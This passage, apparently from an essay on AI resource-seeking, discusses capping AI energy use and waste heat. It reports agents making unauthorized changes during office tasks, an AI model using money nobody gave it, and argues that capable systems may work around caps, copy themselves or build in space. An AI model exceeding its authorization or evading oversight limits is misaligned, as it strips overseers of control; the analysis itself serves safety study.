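*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how well agents keep to what a user has authorized. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, carried out office tasks such as forwarding emails and moving meetings. They made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 percent. Many of these changes were small, and the rate fell to 7.6 percent when only changes visible to outsiders counted. In a separate test of three models, a rule requiring confirmation cut violations by 52 to 71 percent but lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

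When a person approves power stations one at a time, no single request looks dangerous, because each station adds only two millionths of a degree. Approving 3.4 million of them at one a minute would take more than six years without a break. The approver would need a running total that included every other system's stations to notice the danger.

A spending limit is easier to apply. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1 million a day buys about 830 megawatts of continuous power, but it would buy a thousand times as much if energy became a thousand times cheaper. The limit would also fail if the system could spend its own earnings, or use money that nobody had given it, as one of OpenAI's models did with a cryptocurrency wallet.

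The most direct limit on waste heat is a cap on energy use. A data center's electricity meter also measures its heat quite accurately, and engineers can add the power station's heat to the total. A cap doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will do or judge its intentions. But it works only if the system gets its power from a source that someone meters and can switch off.

Laws adopted by the end of 2025 used some of these measurements, mostly to decide which companies to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers above either threshold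 may still train larger models.

Energy law came closer to what the heat case requires. A 2023 European directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, generally those of 75 megawatts or more, to install equipment that can cut their demand in a grid emergency. This equipment could also help enforce a cap, although the law's purpose is to prevent blackouts. None of these four laws limits the total heat that AI systems may release.

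Thresholds for each site or model would not limit total heat. A thousand data centers of 499 kilowatts would together have almost 500 megawatts of computing equipment, and none would have to report under the European rule. To limit heat, a government would have to set the total first and then divide it. For example, a worldwide limit of 1 watt per square meter would allow about 510 terawatts, roughly 25 times present energy use. Divided equally, that would give a thousand systems about half a terawatt each, or a million systems about half a gigawatt each. Permits should apply to units of energy, because a permit for each system would reward a system for copying itself.

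No single government could set that total for the planet. The cap would also leave systems free to build in space, where they could still block sunlight from reaching the Earth.

### Managing resource-seeking

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that developers should manage instrumental goals such as resource-seeking, because any complex artifact with a goal will pursue them to some extent, and developers cannot remove this tendency by fixing errors one at a time. It recommends that they define which actions a system can take, restrict those actions where necessary, and arrange the system's surroundings to keep its instrumental goals within acceptable bounds.

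This is a sensible approach to ordinary systems. An agent that never acquired computing time or access to files would be useless, as the SafeLife agent was when its penalty was too high. But the word "acceptable" doesn't specify who sets the bounds or whether they apply to each system separately or to all systems combined. This matters for waste heat because a thousand systems can together produce a fatal amount even if each stays within a bound that would be reasonable for one system alone.

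A more basic objection to all these limits is that a capable system has reason to work around a limit if its goals don't include the limit's purpose. Building the limit into the objective as a penalty only partly solves this. The system would then act to keep the penalty low, but that does little for people if the formula leaves out something they need. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar point about adding rules against unacceptable behavior. A perfectly specified safety goal would remove most of the danger from instrumental goals, but specifying it is as hard as specifying any other goal.

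The objection is weaker for a system that has almost finished a bounded task, because it may lose more by evading a cap than by accepting it. But the same cap could be nearly useless against a system with an open-ended goal and its own power stations.
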